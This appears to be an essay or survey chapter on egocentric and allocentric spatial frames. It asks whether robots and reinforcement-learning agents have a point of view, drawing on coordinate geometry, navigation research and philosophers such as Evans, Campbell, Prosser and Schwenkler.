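# Egocentric Spatial Frames and Points of View in Embodied and Reinforcement-Learning Agents

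## Frames of reference and what "point of view" can mean

A spatial frame of reference is a system for stating where things are. It has an origin, from which distances are measured, and axes, which fix directions. Many robots, and many simulated agents that learn by trial and error, use frames that move with them. For example, the range finder on a robot vacuum cleaner locates a chair leg forty centimetres ahead and a little to the left, and the reading changes when the robot turns. Philosophers and psychologists describe human perception in similar terms, and they commonly add that a creature which perceives things as ahead of it or to its left has a point of view on them. This raises the question of whether the robot also has a point of view.

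We can place any object at the origin of a coordinate system with simple arithmetic, whether it is an agent or a lamp. So if agent-centred coordinates ever amount to a point of view, something besides the coordinates must account for it.

### Egocentric and allocentric frames

An *egocentric frame* is a coordinate system whose origin and axes are fixed to the agent's body or sensors, so that things lie ahead, behind, left or right. An *allocentric frame* is fixed to the surroundings, such as a street grid or a floor plan with its origin in a corner of the room. The agent's *pose* is its position and heading. On a flat floor, two numbers give the position and one gives the heading.

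*Putting Egocentric and Allocentric into Perspective* (Meilinger and Vosgerau, 2010) takes its definitions from the psychologist Roberta Klatzky, who describes egocentric relations as running from self to object and allocentric relations as running from object to object. When an agent moves, it must update every egocentric coordinate, but the allocentric coordinates of stationary objects stay the same. People who have lost track of which way they are facing can still remember the shape of the room.

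An agent can have several egocentric frames. An object has a position relative to the retina, the head, the trunk and the hand, and a robot adds the frames of its cameras and grippers. Positions in one frame can be converted into another if the angles and offsets of the joints between them are available. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the left in the head and the head points 30 degrees to the left on the trunk, an object straight ahead of the eyes is 50 degrees to the left relative to the trunk, ignoring the small distances between the frames' centres. The same applies to touch. Someone who gropes across a table with closed eyes and hits a cup can derive the cup's position relative to the trunk from the position of the hand. Meilinger and Vosgerau treat the trunk as the usual centre for navigation, which reflects what walking requires rather than any geometric advantage of that frame.

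### The conversion, and the lamp

Let x run east and y run north on the floor plan, and let the heading φ be the angle anticlockwise from east. An object at p has the following position p' in the frame of an agent at p_agent:

p' = R(−φ)(p − p_agent)

The subtraction moves the origin to the agent. R(−φ) is the matrix that rotates the plane by −φ, and it lines the axes up with the agent's heading. Written out, with x' as distance forward and y' as distance to the left:

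x' = (x − x_agent) cos φ + (y − y_agent) sin φ

y' = −(x − x_agent) sin φ + (y − y_agent) cos φ

For example, an agent at (3,4) faces north, so φ = 90°, and a target is at (5,4). The difference between their positions is (2,0), which the rotation turns into (0,−2), so the target is two units directly to the agent's right. If the agent turns to face east, φ becomes 0° and the rotation leaves the difference unchanged at (2,0). The target is now two units straight ahead, although it has not moved.

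If a desk lamp stands at (5,1) with its head pointing north, the same formula puts the target at (3,0), three units ahead of the lamp, and the agent at (3,2), three units ahead and two to the left. These coordinates are as correct as the agent's, but nobody thinks that calculating them gives the lamp a point of view. The formula alone therefore cannot be what gives the agent one.

The lamp example has a practical counterpart. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to the inputs of game-playing agents, and they call the object at the origin the *anchor*. In most of their games, the anchor is the figure that the agent controls. In table football, where the agent controls eleven figures at once, the anchor is the ball. They also prove that shifting or rotating an entire scene, anchor included, leaves the anchor-relative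 coordinates unchanged. The proof holds for any object in the scene, including a static landmark. Lamp-centred coordinates therefore share the best-known mathematical advantage of agent-centred ones, which is that the same arrangement has the same coordinates wherever it occurs.

*Coordinate bookkeeping* is the use of agent-centred coordinates where the agent is just one convenient origin among others. A *perspectival frame* is an egocentric frame that also meets whatever further condition a given theory sets for counting as a point of view. One possible condition is that the frame must guide the agent's own actions.

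### What the pose adds

Given the pose, the conversion runs backwards as easily as forwards:

p = R(φ)p' + p_agent

For the north-facing agent, rotating (0,−2) gives (2,0), and adding (3,4) recovers (5,4). An agent that has its pose can therefore convert between the frames. A map plus a pose contains the same information as egocentric coordinates plus a pose, so it is hard to locate a point of view in the information itself. If the point of view is anywhere, it is more likely to be in how the agent stores or uses the information.

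Without the agent's pose, the egocentric coordinates (0,−2) could describe a target anywhere on the map. If only the agent's position is known, and not its heading, the target could be anywhere on a circle of radius two around it. A robot leaving the lift in a hotel with identical floors gets the same egocentric readings on each floor, so it cannot tell from them which floor it is on. The readings still preserve the distances between objects, the angles they form, and their clockwise order. Derstroff and colleagues note that their method discards the anchor's absolute pose, and that this does little harm in most of their games because walls and other static objects remain among the inputs and can serve as landmarks.

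An agent can also do a good deal with no absolute pose at all, provided it keeps track of its own movements. If it travels by d (measured in its old frame) and turns by an angle Δφ, each remembered position changes by a rule of the same form:

p'_new = R(−Δφ)(p'_old − d)

A quarter-turn to the right takes the target from (0,−2) to (2,0), and one step forward brings it to (1,0). The agent makes these updates without a floor plan, but small errors in d and Δφ accumulate from step to step. *Mind Meets Space* (Bui, Debnath and colleagues, 2025), a survey of spatial reasoning in AI agents, describes the other common arrangement, in which the agent stores each past view with its pose at the time, transforms all the views into one allocentric map, and projects the map back into whatever viewpoint it needs next.

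### Agents that learn from what they sense

Much of the evidence about artificial agents comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by acting and receiving scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the agent holds an internal state z, and its *policy* π, usually a trained network, uses that state to choose an action a = π(z). The environment returns an *observation*, such as a camera image, which the agent combines with its old state and last action to form a new state. The cycle then repeats. A *reward* function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of these numbers.

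In the simplest version of the theory, the observation contains everything relevant about the environment, as it does for a chess program. A robot with a forward-facing camera gets only part of this information, because walls block its view and half the room is behind it. This is called *partial observability*, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives egocentric observation as a standard case. The textbook remedies are to feed the policy a stack of recent observations or to use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next. This summary is an example of a *latent state*, an internal variable that a network computes from its inputs and that nobody observes directly.

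*StateLinFormer* (2026), a paper on long-term memory in navigation, defines the hidden state of the environment to include both the layout of the scene and the agent's own pose. In this formalism, the agent's pose is one more unobserved fact, like the position of a sofa, and nothing in the mathematics marks it as being about the agent in any deeper sense.

*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) shows what memory must do when the viewpoint moves. Its wheeled-legged robot receives its goal as a position in its own frame, acts in that frame and sees through a single forward-facing stereo camera. Because the robot moves, its old and new observations come from different places and do not align. Classical robotics aligns them with explicit rotations and translations, but a recurrent network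 trained end to end, from camera to motor command, has to learn some equivalent.

The standard recurrent designs were good at remembering the order of observations but poor at aligning views from different positions, especially when the viewpoint changed quickly. Yang and colleagues modified the recurrent unit to make such transformations easier to learn, and navigation performance rose by 23.5% overall. The modified agent also outperformed one that used an explicit map by 29.6% and one that stacked past observations by 105%. An agent with only egocentric input evidently benefits greatly from capturing the geometry of its own movement correctly. Whether this gives it a point of view depends on what the phrase means.

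### Four senses of "point of view"

"Point of view" can mean at least four things: a geometric viewpoint, content organised around the agent's own position, the agent's representation of itself as itself, and conscious experience from a standpoint. A machine might have some of these without the others.

A *geometric viewpoint* is a place from which a scene is projected. In a camera, rays converge on a lens, near things hide far ones, and the camera's position can be worked out from the photograph. A security camera has a viewpoint in this sense, but the lamp does not, because it has coordinates but forms no image. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, describe a similar "weak" first-person perspective as a purely geometrical feature of an egocentric model of reality, with a centre of projection as its origin. This requires somewhat more than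 a camera has, because the model must also represent the body as a whole and the perspective must originate inside that represented body. *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, which restates the definition, calls this kind of perspective passive.

*Content organised from here* means that the agent's internal states, and not just its sensor readings, represent things as near or far, to the left or right, within reach or out of it. Having images from a viewpoint does not guarantee this. *EgoGapBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes the ability to interpret first-person footage from the ability to understand a scene from the observer's standpoint. The two abilities usually occur together, but one can occur without the other when other agents are in the scene or the observer's own body is out of shot. Current models struggle to choose suitable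 actions when the image contains no cues from the observer's body.

In *For-me-ness*, the philosopher Roberto Sá Pereira (2026) calls the most modest form of this kind of content egocentric registration. The system encodes information in a body-centred frame and uses it to guide perception and action, but does not represent the subject as a persisting individual and need not be conscious of anything. Susanna Schellenberg uses a related term, *de hinc* representation, for representing the world "from here" without representing oneself as a self.

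*De se* representation, or representation of oneself as oneself, is the kind people express with the word "I". A warehouse robot, unit 7, might have a live map of the whole fleet, itself included. It could have unit 7's position to the centimetre and still fail to brake when unit 7 nears a wall, if nothing in it connects "unit 7" with the machine whose brakes it controls. More facts about unit 7 would not fix this. Blanke and Metzinger distinguish two demanding forms of first-person perspective. In the "strong" form, the system represents itself, as a whole, as directed at some object, for instance as looking at a cup. In the "cognitive" form, it also has the concept of a subject of experience and applies that concept to itself. They suggest that perhaps only humans have such concepts.

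*Conscious experience from a standpoint* is what most people have in mind when they wonder whether something has an inner life. The clinical cases in Blanke and Metzinger show that this standpoint can differ from the position of the sense organs. During an out-of-body experience, patients seem to be located, and to see, from a position that is usually above their physical body. In heautoscopy, a rarer condition in which patients see a double of themselves, some feel that they are in both places at once. Blanke and Metzinger conclude that the simplest conscious selfhood consists of identification with a whole body, a location in space and time, and the weak perspective described above. They do not include agency, and they hold that a disembodied artificial system with no means of acting could in principle meet these conditions.

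Philosophers disagree about how experience relates to the egocentric frame. Phenomenologists such as Dan Zahavi maintain that every conscious experience includes a sense of being one's own. Sá Pereira replies that the evidence for this sense comes from descriptions that already assume it, and that a feeling of ownership arises only when egocentric content becomes part of a lasting self-model used for memory, report and deliberation. Both sides accept that experience is perspectival, but on Sá Pereira's account the egocentric frame can function without a feeling of ownership. If he is right, finding such a frame in a robot is not evidence that the robot feels anything to be its own.

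We must therefore decide which of these senses a piece of evidence concerns before counting it for or against anything. A theorem about anchors concerns coordinates, so it bears at most on geometric viewpoints. If a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity such as position out of a network's internal activity, recovers "two metres to the left" from a navigation agent, that is some evidence that the agent has content organised from its own location. The evidence is stronger if the agent's behaviour changes when an experimenter alters that activity. The result of Yang and colleagues is less direct evidence of the same kind, since they measured how well the robot navigates. Testing for *de se* representation requires tasks that an agent can pass only by picking itself out, preferably from among look-alikes. The human evidence about conscious experience rests largely on patients' reports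 of where they seemed to be, and a robot's coordinates are not comparable to such reports.

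## Philosophical arguments about what makes a frame egocentric

The difficulty with the desk lamp also arises when the object at the origin is a perceiver. Suppose a shopper glances into a dark window and sees her reflection with a bus bearing down on it, without recognising the figure as herself. She sees the bus in a certain direction from an object that is in fact herself, but she does not jump. In 1992 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke considered whether seeing something in an egocentric direction could just be seeing it in a direction from something that is in fact oneself. He judged this definition "too weak", in a passage quoted in the course handout *self representation* (2009).

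Most accounts of what the shopper lacks involve action, and we can test them on three machines. A wall-mounted security camera logs the bearing of anything that moves ("person, 30 degrees left"), but nothing it does depends on the log. A basic robot vacuum has only one rule, which is to stop and turn when its range finder detects something less than ten centimetres ahead. A navigation agent, like the robot of Yang and colleagues, has a camera and a recurrent network trained to reach goals given in its own frame. All three machines measure from an origin fixed to their own bodies.

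### Evans and the link to behaviour

Much of the modern discussion starts from Gareth Evans's posthumous book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Briscoe (2009), in *Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception*, reads Evans as claiming that perceptual experience presents things in egocentric terms, and that these terms get their meaning partly from their connections with the subject's actions. On the first claim, seeing a matchbox means seeing it ahead or behind, to the left or the right. For Evans, an egocentric space exists only for an animal in which "a complex network of connections" links perception to behaviour.

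On Briscoe's reading, the second claim means that people who hear a noise on their left have a practical grasp of which way they would have reason to turn, point or walk if they wanted to do so towards the noise, not that they must turn towards it. Evans noticed that we use the same vocabulary for what we perceive and for what we are about to do ("it's on the left", "go left"), and thought this was no coincidence. Left and right are the clearest example, since it is hard to explain the difference between them without raising a hand.

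Evans also held that hearing, touch and sight share a frame: "There is only one egocentric space, because there is only one behavioural space." A noise on the left and a tap on the left shoulder call for the same turn of the body. *The structure of egocentric space* accepts this conclusion but considers his reasoning too quick, and supports the conclusion with an imaginary subject called Split, who sees from one virtual body, hears from a second and feels from a third. Even if the three bodies occupy the same place, Split does not have a single perspective. Converting coordinates between the senses would not be enough to give Split one, because a system could convert between pairs of senses as needed without ever bringing all the information together. According to the paper, Split lacks the single body through which ordinary perceivers act on whatever any of their senses presents.

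The security camera fails Evans's test because its bearings don't guide any behaviour. If we mount it on a motor that turns the lens towards whatever moves, "30 degrees left" becomes connected with turning left, but with nothing else. The vacuum connects "close ahead" with turning away. But if a separate sensor stops it at the top of the stairs, and the two circuits share nothing, the vacuum has two reflexes and no common space in which both the chair leg and the stairs have places. The navigation agent does better if it uses the same internal estimate of the goal's location to drive there, go round an obstacle and resume its course. Evans asks for a complex network of connections but doesn't say how complex, so meeting his test is a matter of degree.

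Some philosophers question whether direction depends on action. *The structure of egocentric space* quotes Dominic Gregory, who finds it "bizarre" to derive the directions of sights and sounds from action-involving relationships. Dokic (1997), in *La signification des expressions égocentriques*, raises the possibility that we perceive only spatial relations among things, one of which is a body. On this view, I see that this cup is a certain distance from this hand, and calling the hand mine adds nothing to the spatial content. Perception would then be centred on the body only in the sense that the body is in the middle of the scene.

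Inverting glasses seem to refute this. They turn the visual scene upside down while leaving every visible thing at the same distance from every other, suggesting that apparent position involves more than those distances. Dokic replies that the glasses do change the relations between what the wearer sees and what the wearer feels. The visible ceiling, which was near the felt head, is now near the felt feet. If hearing, balance and the felt position of the limbs all flipped together with vision, he argues, nothing would seem different. Dokic still gives action a role, though a smaller one than Evans did. In a case he takes from Wittgenstein, a perfectly symmetrical person faces a clock without numerals and has to tell a hand at nine from a hand at three. Dokic suggests that we tell such regions apart partly through practical abilities such as pointing.

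The "two visual systems" hypothesis of David Milner and Melvyn Goodale raises a different worry, from neuropsychology. It holds that one stream of visual processing in the brain guides movement and another supports conscious recognition. If so, what we consciously see may not guide our hand movements. Briscoe answers that an Evans-style view claims only that all visual awareness of space involves the possibility of intentional action, not that all visually guided action involves awareness. Evans himself wrote that evolution could have set up useful links between sensing and behaviour long before there was a conscious subject. So if a robot meets Evans's condition on perception and behaviour, that is no evidence that it experiences anything.

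### Placing egocentric space on a map

Evans set a further requirement for objective thought, meaning thought about things as existing independently of the thinker. According to *Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018), his theory holds that to think about a particular object, the thinker must be able to distinguish it from all others. A physical object is distinguished by its location in objective space, the space of kilometres and compass points. Perception lets the thinker locate the object in egocentric space. The thinker must then be able to coordinate egocentric space with objective space, so that "over there" picks out one place in the world.

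I don't need to know the location already, as long as I have the practical ability to find it. In one of Evans's examples, someone hears a beetle gnawing inside a beam and could home in on it. A footballer on television is different, because the pictures give the viewer plenty of information but no way to get to the player. The viewer can think of him only through a description, such as "the person these pictures come from". A guard who watches our camera's footage without knowing where the camera is faces the same limitation.

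If an installer measures the camera's position and heading, the arithmetic of the previous section converts each logged bearing, given a distance, into a point on the floor plan. This gives the camera a mechanical version of the coordination Evans required, although its bearings still don't meet his condition that they be connected to action. The basic vacuum has the connection to action but no map. A vacuum that also maps the flat has both, and a trained navigation agent might too, depending on what its latent state contains. Evans would not have regarded the conversion alone as thought, because a thinker must also understand what it is for the location given by the bearing and the point on the map to be the same place.

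It is also unclear how far objective thought can do without egocentric thought. Cussins, in *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, examines a popular reading on which Evans's objective thought is from no point of view at all. He imagines a creature with only that kind of thought, a "Fregean Angel", and asks how it could tell apart two triangles of the same shape. We would think of one as on the left and the other as on the right. The Angel can't, so to tell them apart it would have to have the whole world before it at once, inside a fixed border, and identify each triangle by its place relative to the border. Cussins concludes that human thought is not an imperfect version of the Angel's. Grush's *Introduction* to a set of essays on Evans proposes instead that objectivity comes from coordinating many frames, each of which may be partly subjective.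 A robot that constantly corrects its floor plan against its camera, and its camera against its wheels, fits this proposal better than a robot with a perfect map.

### Campbell and causal indexicals

According to Dokic, John Campbell's *Past, Space and Self* (1994) distinguishes a geometrical notion of egocentric space, which requires only that the body be at the centre, from a psychological notion, which concerns the role the frame plays for the subject. A body-centred frame can therefore be used non-egocentrically. For example, someone filling in an accident report may write "the van was two metres to the left of the pedestrian", where the pedestrian was the writer. The coordinates have the writer's body at their origin, but they do not guide any movement, and an insurer could use them equally well. The security camera's log is body-centred in the same way.

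In the same book, Campbell introduced the notion of a *causal indexical*. The reference of an ordinary indexical, such as "I" or "here", depends on who says it and where, while the reference of a causal indexical depends on what its user can do or withstand. *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* (Prosser, 2015) discusses Campbell's example "heavy", in the sense in which a suitcase may be heavy for me and not for you. When I lift the case, I can judge that it is heavy without measuring it and comparing the result with a figure for my own strength. "Within reach" and "too hot to touch" work similarly. Grasping such a representation consists in putting it directly to use, for instance by leaving the suitcase where it is, and requires no theory of one's own muscles.

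Campbell's lecture *Objects and Objectivity* (1994) shows how much navigation this allows. Rats in a tank of cloudy water learn to find a platform hidden under the surface. On one model, the rat records its distance from each visible landmark while standing on the platform. On the next trial, it compares its current distances with the recorded ones. It tends to swim towards landmarks that are now farther away than they were from the platform and away from those that are nearer, and its course combines all these tendencies. The rat uses its spatial relations to the landmarks without having to think about them, and Campbell says that such an animal "need not be thinking of itself at all". Its grasp that it must touch the platform to use it consists in swimming there.

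Campbell applies the same reasoning to a kind of map. In an early model by the neuroscientist John O'Keefe, an animal finds the geometrical centre of its surroundings and a fixed direction across them, then stores the position of each goal relative to that centre. This frame is allocentric, but for Campbell the map does not amount to detached thought about space, because its significance still lies entirely in how the animal uses it to get around. His model of detached thought is a diary, a narrative of events whose point does not depend on anything the writer is about to do. Our camera's log resembles a diary only superficially, because the camera records events without understanding, as Campbell's narrator does, how earlier ones brought about later ones.

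By Campbell's standard, the vacuum has at least the beginnings of an egocentric frame. Its ten-centimetre threshold marks what is too close for that particular machine because it reflects the vacuum's braking distance, which the vacuum doesn't represent anywhere. A trained navigation agent may have many such thresholds that nobody specified. If it learned to move in a wide body, it might treat a half-metre gap as impassable, and it might still do so after an engineer moved the same network to a narrower body, until it was trained further. However, Campbell describes the animal's grasp of space as a matter of intentional action, and stopping at a threshold may not count as intentional action in either machine.

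### Pengi

The computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program around representations of this kind. *Pengi* (1987) describes the program playing a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks and killer bees. The penguin can kick a block so that it slides and crushes a bee, and the bees can do the same to the penguin. A conventional planning program of the period would have given every block and bee its own symbol, tracked their positions in a model, and used it to plan a sequence of moves.

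Pengi represented things by the part they played in what the penguin was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I'm pushing", instead of keeping an inventory of objects. Agre and Chapman called this *deictic* representation, after the linguistic term for words like "this" and "there". If one bee gave up the chase and another took over, the second became "the bee that is chasing me", and Pengi responded the same way without reasoning about which bee was which. To find out which object filled a role, Pengi ran simple visual operations, such as placing a marker on an object or checking whether anything stood in a line between two markers. A network of logic gates turned the results into the next move. The program could get behind a block, kick it at a bee, and run away when a bee came after it.

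Pengi viewed the whole screen from above rather than through the penguin's eyes, but everything it picked out mattered for the penguin's next move. The security camera has a viewpoint and an origin at its own body, but its bearings do not guide any action. A first-person image is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an action-relative representation. We should be careful with the word "me" in descriptions of Pengi, because Agre and Chapman wrote those phrases for human readers. The program itself contained markers and gates, and a bee counted as chasing *me* because the output of those gates moved this penguin.

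### Skills, labels and needs

Rick Grush recasts Evans's behavioural dispositions as skills. According to the summary in his *Introduction*, sensory input gets spatial content only by preparing an organism to exercise spatially directed skills that it already has. I see a red light as "over there" because the sensation enables me to turn my eyes to it and move my hand to where it is. Grush argues that there is reason to think visual experience is not intrinsically spatial and becomes so through its connection with skills, even though vision seems spatial whatever we can do with it. His view also applies to the navigation agent, whose network can't use the numbers that give the goal's position before training but responds to the same numbers with a turn of the right size afterwards. On a skill account, the input has acquired spatial content for the agent, although its format hasn't changed.

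Peacocke's positive proposal, which is more geometrical, specifies the content of an experience by a *scenario*. We fix an origin and three axes, labelling the origin as the centre of the chest and the axes as the body's forward-back, left-right and up-down directions. We then say which ways of filling the surrounding space with surfaces, colours and textures would make the experience correct. Because the labels tie the frame to the body, the content can change while the image stays the same. In Peacocke's example, a visitor looks at Buckingham Palace with face and chest towards it, then keeps looking while turning the body to the right. The view is identical, but the Palace is no longer straight ahead. He allows that some experiences need several labelled frames at once, for instance when a hand is exploring an object.

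A robot can easily match this. If its camera sits on a turntable and a sensor reads the turntable's angle, the same image will lead to different wheel commands depending on which way the base is facing. The question does not arise for our wall camera or for a navigation agent with a rigidly mounted camera, because neither has a body that can turn independently of its lens. An engineer could also write "left" and "right" beside the numbers in the camera's log. Those labels would mean something to the engineer, but they would matter to the machine only if they affected what it does, which brings us back to Evans.

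*The structure of egocentric space* also distinguishes the body that contains a frame's origin from the body that controls how the frame turns. Normally these are the same body. P. F. Strawson imagined a subject who sees from the location of one body in the direction set by the orientation of another. Someone who flies a drone through goggles, aiming its camera with head movements, is in roughly this situation, because the frame's origin is in the drone but the pilot's head turns the frame. A frame can therefore be centred on the agent in one respect and not in the other. Training experiments rely on this distinction when they move the origin to another object but leave the controls alone.

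Tyler Burge (2022), in *Egocentric Indexing in Perceptual Spatial and Temporal Frameworks*, describes perceptual coordinate systems as having *egocentric indexes* that fix a place or a time as the origin. He regards these indexes as forerunners of indexical words. On his account, the index also ties the origin to motivation, because events at or near it bear directly on the perceiver's needs and goals in a way that events elsewhere do not. For example, a rock flying towards the origin is a reason to duck. Knowles (2013), in *Perdurance and Personhood*, notes a more specific form of egocentric indexing in Burge's work, the *de se* form, which figures in intentional agency, inference and the use of perception.

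The camera has an origin but no needs, and it records a rock flying toward the lens as it would any other object, by its bearing. The other two machines are harder to judge. A vacuum that returns to its dock when the battery runs low behaves as if its own state mattered, and training gave the navigation agent a tendency to avoid whatever reduced its reward. Whether these needs belong to the machine or only to its designers is an old dispute, and describing the machine's coordinates will not settle it. Burge would probably rule out some machines before the question of needs arises. He separates genuine representation of time from simpler timing systems in animals that represent nothing, and a single-threshold controller looks like the spatial equivalent of those systems.

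### Does action require an "I"?

Most of these proposals assume that acting depends on information in a special first-person form. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn bag. He stopped only when he realised that *he* was making the mess. Many philosophers concluded that the thoughts we express with "I", "here" and "now" are essential to action.

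Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2014). They point out that any two names for one thing can produce the same kind of gap. Someone can want to meet Superman and ignore Clark Kent, and nobody infers that "Superman" has a special role in action. They also describe an agent that chooses among its available actions using third-person beliefs and desires. Unit 7, the warehouse robot of the previous section, could work like this. It computes that unit 7 is near a wall, it has a standing goal that unit 7 should not hit walls, and "brake" is on its list of actions. An engineer has connected the list to the right brakes, so the robot can stop without any thought of the form "I am near a wall."

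Prosser agrees with much of this. He thinks indexical words are dispensable, and he does not think their importance lies in a special kind of content. In his view, action requires a mental state that we often indicate with such words. To illustrate this state, he imagines a creature on a line that catches food by shooting out its tongue whenever a morsel is one metre away. An onlooker predicting when this will happen would normally need to know the positions of both the creature and the food. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it might get from the delay of an echo. It does not need to represent itself as well, so Prosser calls its representation of the distance *first-person redundant*.

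Prosser then argues that action requires states of this sort. R(S, o) represents S as standing in a certain relation to an object o, with S appearing as one thing among others. R({S}, o) is the first-person redundant version, which S might express as "o is to the left". If I am S but have only R(S, o), I am no better placed than anyone else who wants S to do something to o. Like them, I would have to act on S, by pushing or persuading. To do that, I need to represent my relation to S. If I represent this in the third-person form too, the same problem recurs until I reach a representation in which I do not appear as one thing among others. Prosser argues that such a representation is also what David Lewis's two gods lack, who know every proposition true of their world but not which of the two gods they are.

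The regress is a good argument that the chain has to stop somewhere, but it is less clear that it must stop at a *representation*. In unit 7 it stops at a cable. The third-person result "unit 7 is near a wall" goes straight to a set of brakes, and the machine doesn't need to represent whose brakes they are. Cappelen and Dever can say that nothing more is needed. Prosser can answer with his remark that "the possibility of error implies representation". If a technician swaps the labels of units 7 and 8, each robot will brake for the other's walls, and it is natural to say that each is wrong about itself. But we could also say that the technician made the mistake, and which description we choose depends on how broadly we use the word "represent". For our purposes this disagreement matters less, since both sides accept that something must connect the third-person description to a particular body.

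### What a simple controller already satisfies

Prosser's tongue-shooting creature is hardly more complicated than a car that brakes when its parking sensor detects an obstacle. The car responds to one distance and does not compare two positions. The distance at which it brakes is suited to its own brakes, so it has a kind of causal indexical, and what it senses is connected to what it does. The car therefore meets several of the criteria, though few people would say it has a point of view.

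Suppose the desk lamp has a motion sensor that switches it on when someone comes within three metres. The lamp then also responds directly to a single distance from itself. Grush's version of the criterion still excludes it, because switching on is not a spatially *directed* skill, and the lamp does the same thing wherever the visitor stands. If we add a motor that turns the beam towards the visitor, this reason for excluding the lamp also disappears, and the lamp has the same status as the motorised camera.

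The fact that a swivelling lamp and a vacuum cleaner meet these criteria is a problem if we want the criteria to detect self-representation or experience. Nothing in the lamp represents a self, and although Prosser suggests that all conscious experience may be first-person redundant, he does not say that everything first-person redundant is conscious. But Evans and Campbell had the more modest aim of explaining how directions can have any significance for a creature, including one that never thinks about itself. Such an explanation ought to apply to some very simple creatures, so its application to a vacuum cleaner is mildly surprising but does not refute it.

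We learn little about a robot from whether it meets such a low threshold. Evans's remark about a single behavioural space suggests a more useful question, which is how many different actions can use the same piece of spatial information. The swivelling lamp can use "30 degrees left" for only one action. A navigation agent that has learned to drive to a goal may be just as limited, if it can use the goal's location only to drive there. We could test this by giving the agent a new task involving the same location, such as keeping away from it or pointing a camera at it, and measuring how much it has to relearn.

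## Whether seeing from a place represents the perceiver

The swivelling lamp turns towards a visitor without representing itself. Human vision might work the same way, or seeing a visitor on the left might involve seeing where one is. Which of these is true depends on the *content* of the experience, meaning how things have to be for the experience to be accurate.

In *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the ‘Point of View’*, Schwenkler introduces the question with the example of Vashti, whose kidnappers blindfold her, take her to a strange building and tie her to a chair. When they uncover her eyes, she sees red walls, a lamp, a sofa and a lot of dust. She infers from the dust that people rarely use the room. She also concludes that there is a lamp to her left, which may be another inference, or she may just be putting into words what she already sees.

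Schwenkler thinks Vashti is putting the content of her experience into words. According to the *Self-Location Thesis*, visual experience can represent the perceiver's location simply because it is perspectival, even when no part of the perceiver's body is in view. Vashti's experience would then present the lamp as *to the left of me*. The thesis does not require her to recognise herself in anything she sees. Mitchell's *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account* describes a man in a hall of mirrors who, like the shopper at the dark window, fails to recognise his own reflection. If the thesis is right, his experience still locates him as the person with the reflected figure in front of him.

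### The perceiver as a background condition

In "Thought without Representation" (1986), John Perry describes seeing a cup of coffee, reaching out and drinking from it. To do this he needs information about where the cup is relative to him, yet he writes, in a passage Schwenkler quotes, that "no component of my visual experience is a perception of me". Perry answers that an experience can depend on the perceiver without representing him.

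Perry calls something that plays this role an *unarticulated constituent*. When people look out of the window and say "it's raining", they are right only if it is raining where they are, though no word in the sentence refers to that place. Perry imagines a people, the Z-landers, who never travel to or hear from anywhere else. They have no name for Z-land and don't need one, because they only ever talk about rain in Z-land. In Perry's terminology, their weather reports *concern* Z-land but are not about it. Similarly, whether Perry's experience is accurate depends on where he is, but the experience represents only the cup and its direction.

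John Campbell reaches a similar view by contrasting "to the left" with "to my left". "To my left" is relational because it mentions a person, and anyone who understands it can substitute another person, as in "to your left". "To the left" is *monadic*, meaning that it applies to a single object, as "red" does. Campbell argues that monadic terms are enough to state the spatial content of vision, since someone can see a lamp to the left without a general idea of things being to the left of one person or another. Schwenkler calls Perry and Campbell's position the *Minimal View*. Its defenders agree that vision is perspectival, but deny that its content therefore includes the perceiver.

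The Minimal View is attractive mainly because it attributes less content to perception. Mitchell illustrates this with heaviness, which depends on who is lifting, as with Campbell's suitcase. If a man drops a piece of furniture because it feels heavy, we can explain his action without supposing that it feels *heavy for me*. If "to the left" explains Vashti's movements as well as "to my left" does, we have no reason to include her in the content of her perception.

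### The striped drum

Schwenkler's case against the Minimal View rests on an illusion called *vection*, in which people who are sitting still seem to move because they see their surroundings moving. Train passengers sometimes experience it when the train beside theirs pulls out. In the version Schwenkler uses, a person sits inside a large cylinder with vertical stripes on its inner wall, and the cylinder starts to turn. At first the person sees the cylinder turning, but soon it appears still and the person seems to be spinning the other way, so vividly that many people feel dizzy or sick.

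The stripes drift from right to left in both stages. The monadic description, on which a stripe that was to the right is now to the left, therefore fits both experiences equally well, although they are different. A defender of the Minimal View can add that the drum appears to be moving in the first stage and at rest in the second. Schwenkler answers that this only removes a motion from the second stage, whereas people in the drum report a new one. The stripes' drift can't be the new motion, because it was there in the first stage too. He concludes that the new motion is the apparent motion of the perceiver, and that an experience can't present the perceiver as moving without presenting the perceiver as being somewhere.

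The illusion persists in people who know that the drum is turning, which answers the objection that they merely believe they are spinning. A better objection is that the sense of spinning is bodily rather than visual, like the dizziness. Schwenkler thinks that attending to what one sees makes the illusion more vivid and that attending to the other senses weakens it, which would be odd if vision contributed nothing. He concedes that this is an empirical matter. If he is wrong, the drum shows only that perception as a whole locates the perceiver, not that vision does.

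Schwenkler also answers Perry's complaint that he can't see himself. When a cat sits behind a picket fence, we see one continuous cat, even though the slats hide parts of it. Vision may also represent the perceiver's unseen body, as an extreme case of the same phenomenon.

### "Here" instead of "me"

Mitchell agrees that the Minimal View cannot easily explain the drum, and he adds another difficult case. A golfer on the fairway sees a ball flying towards her. A ball can't move towards without moving towards something, so the content of her experience needs a destination. "The ball is approaching" doesn't specify whether it is approaching the golfer or the green, and "the ball is moving towards someone" gives her no particular reason to duck. The obvious completion is "towards me", which seems to support the Self-Location Thesis.

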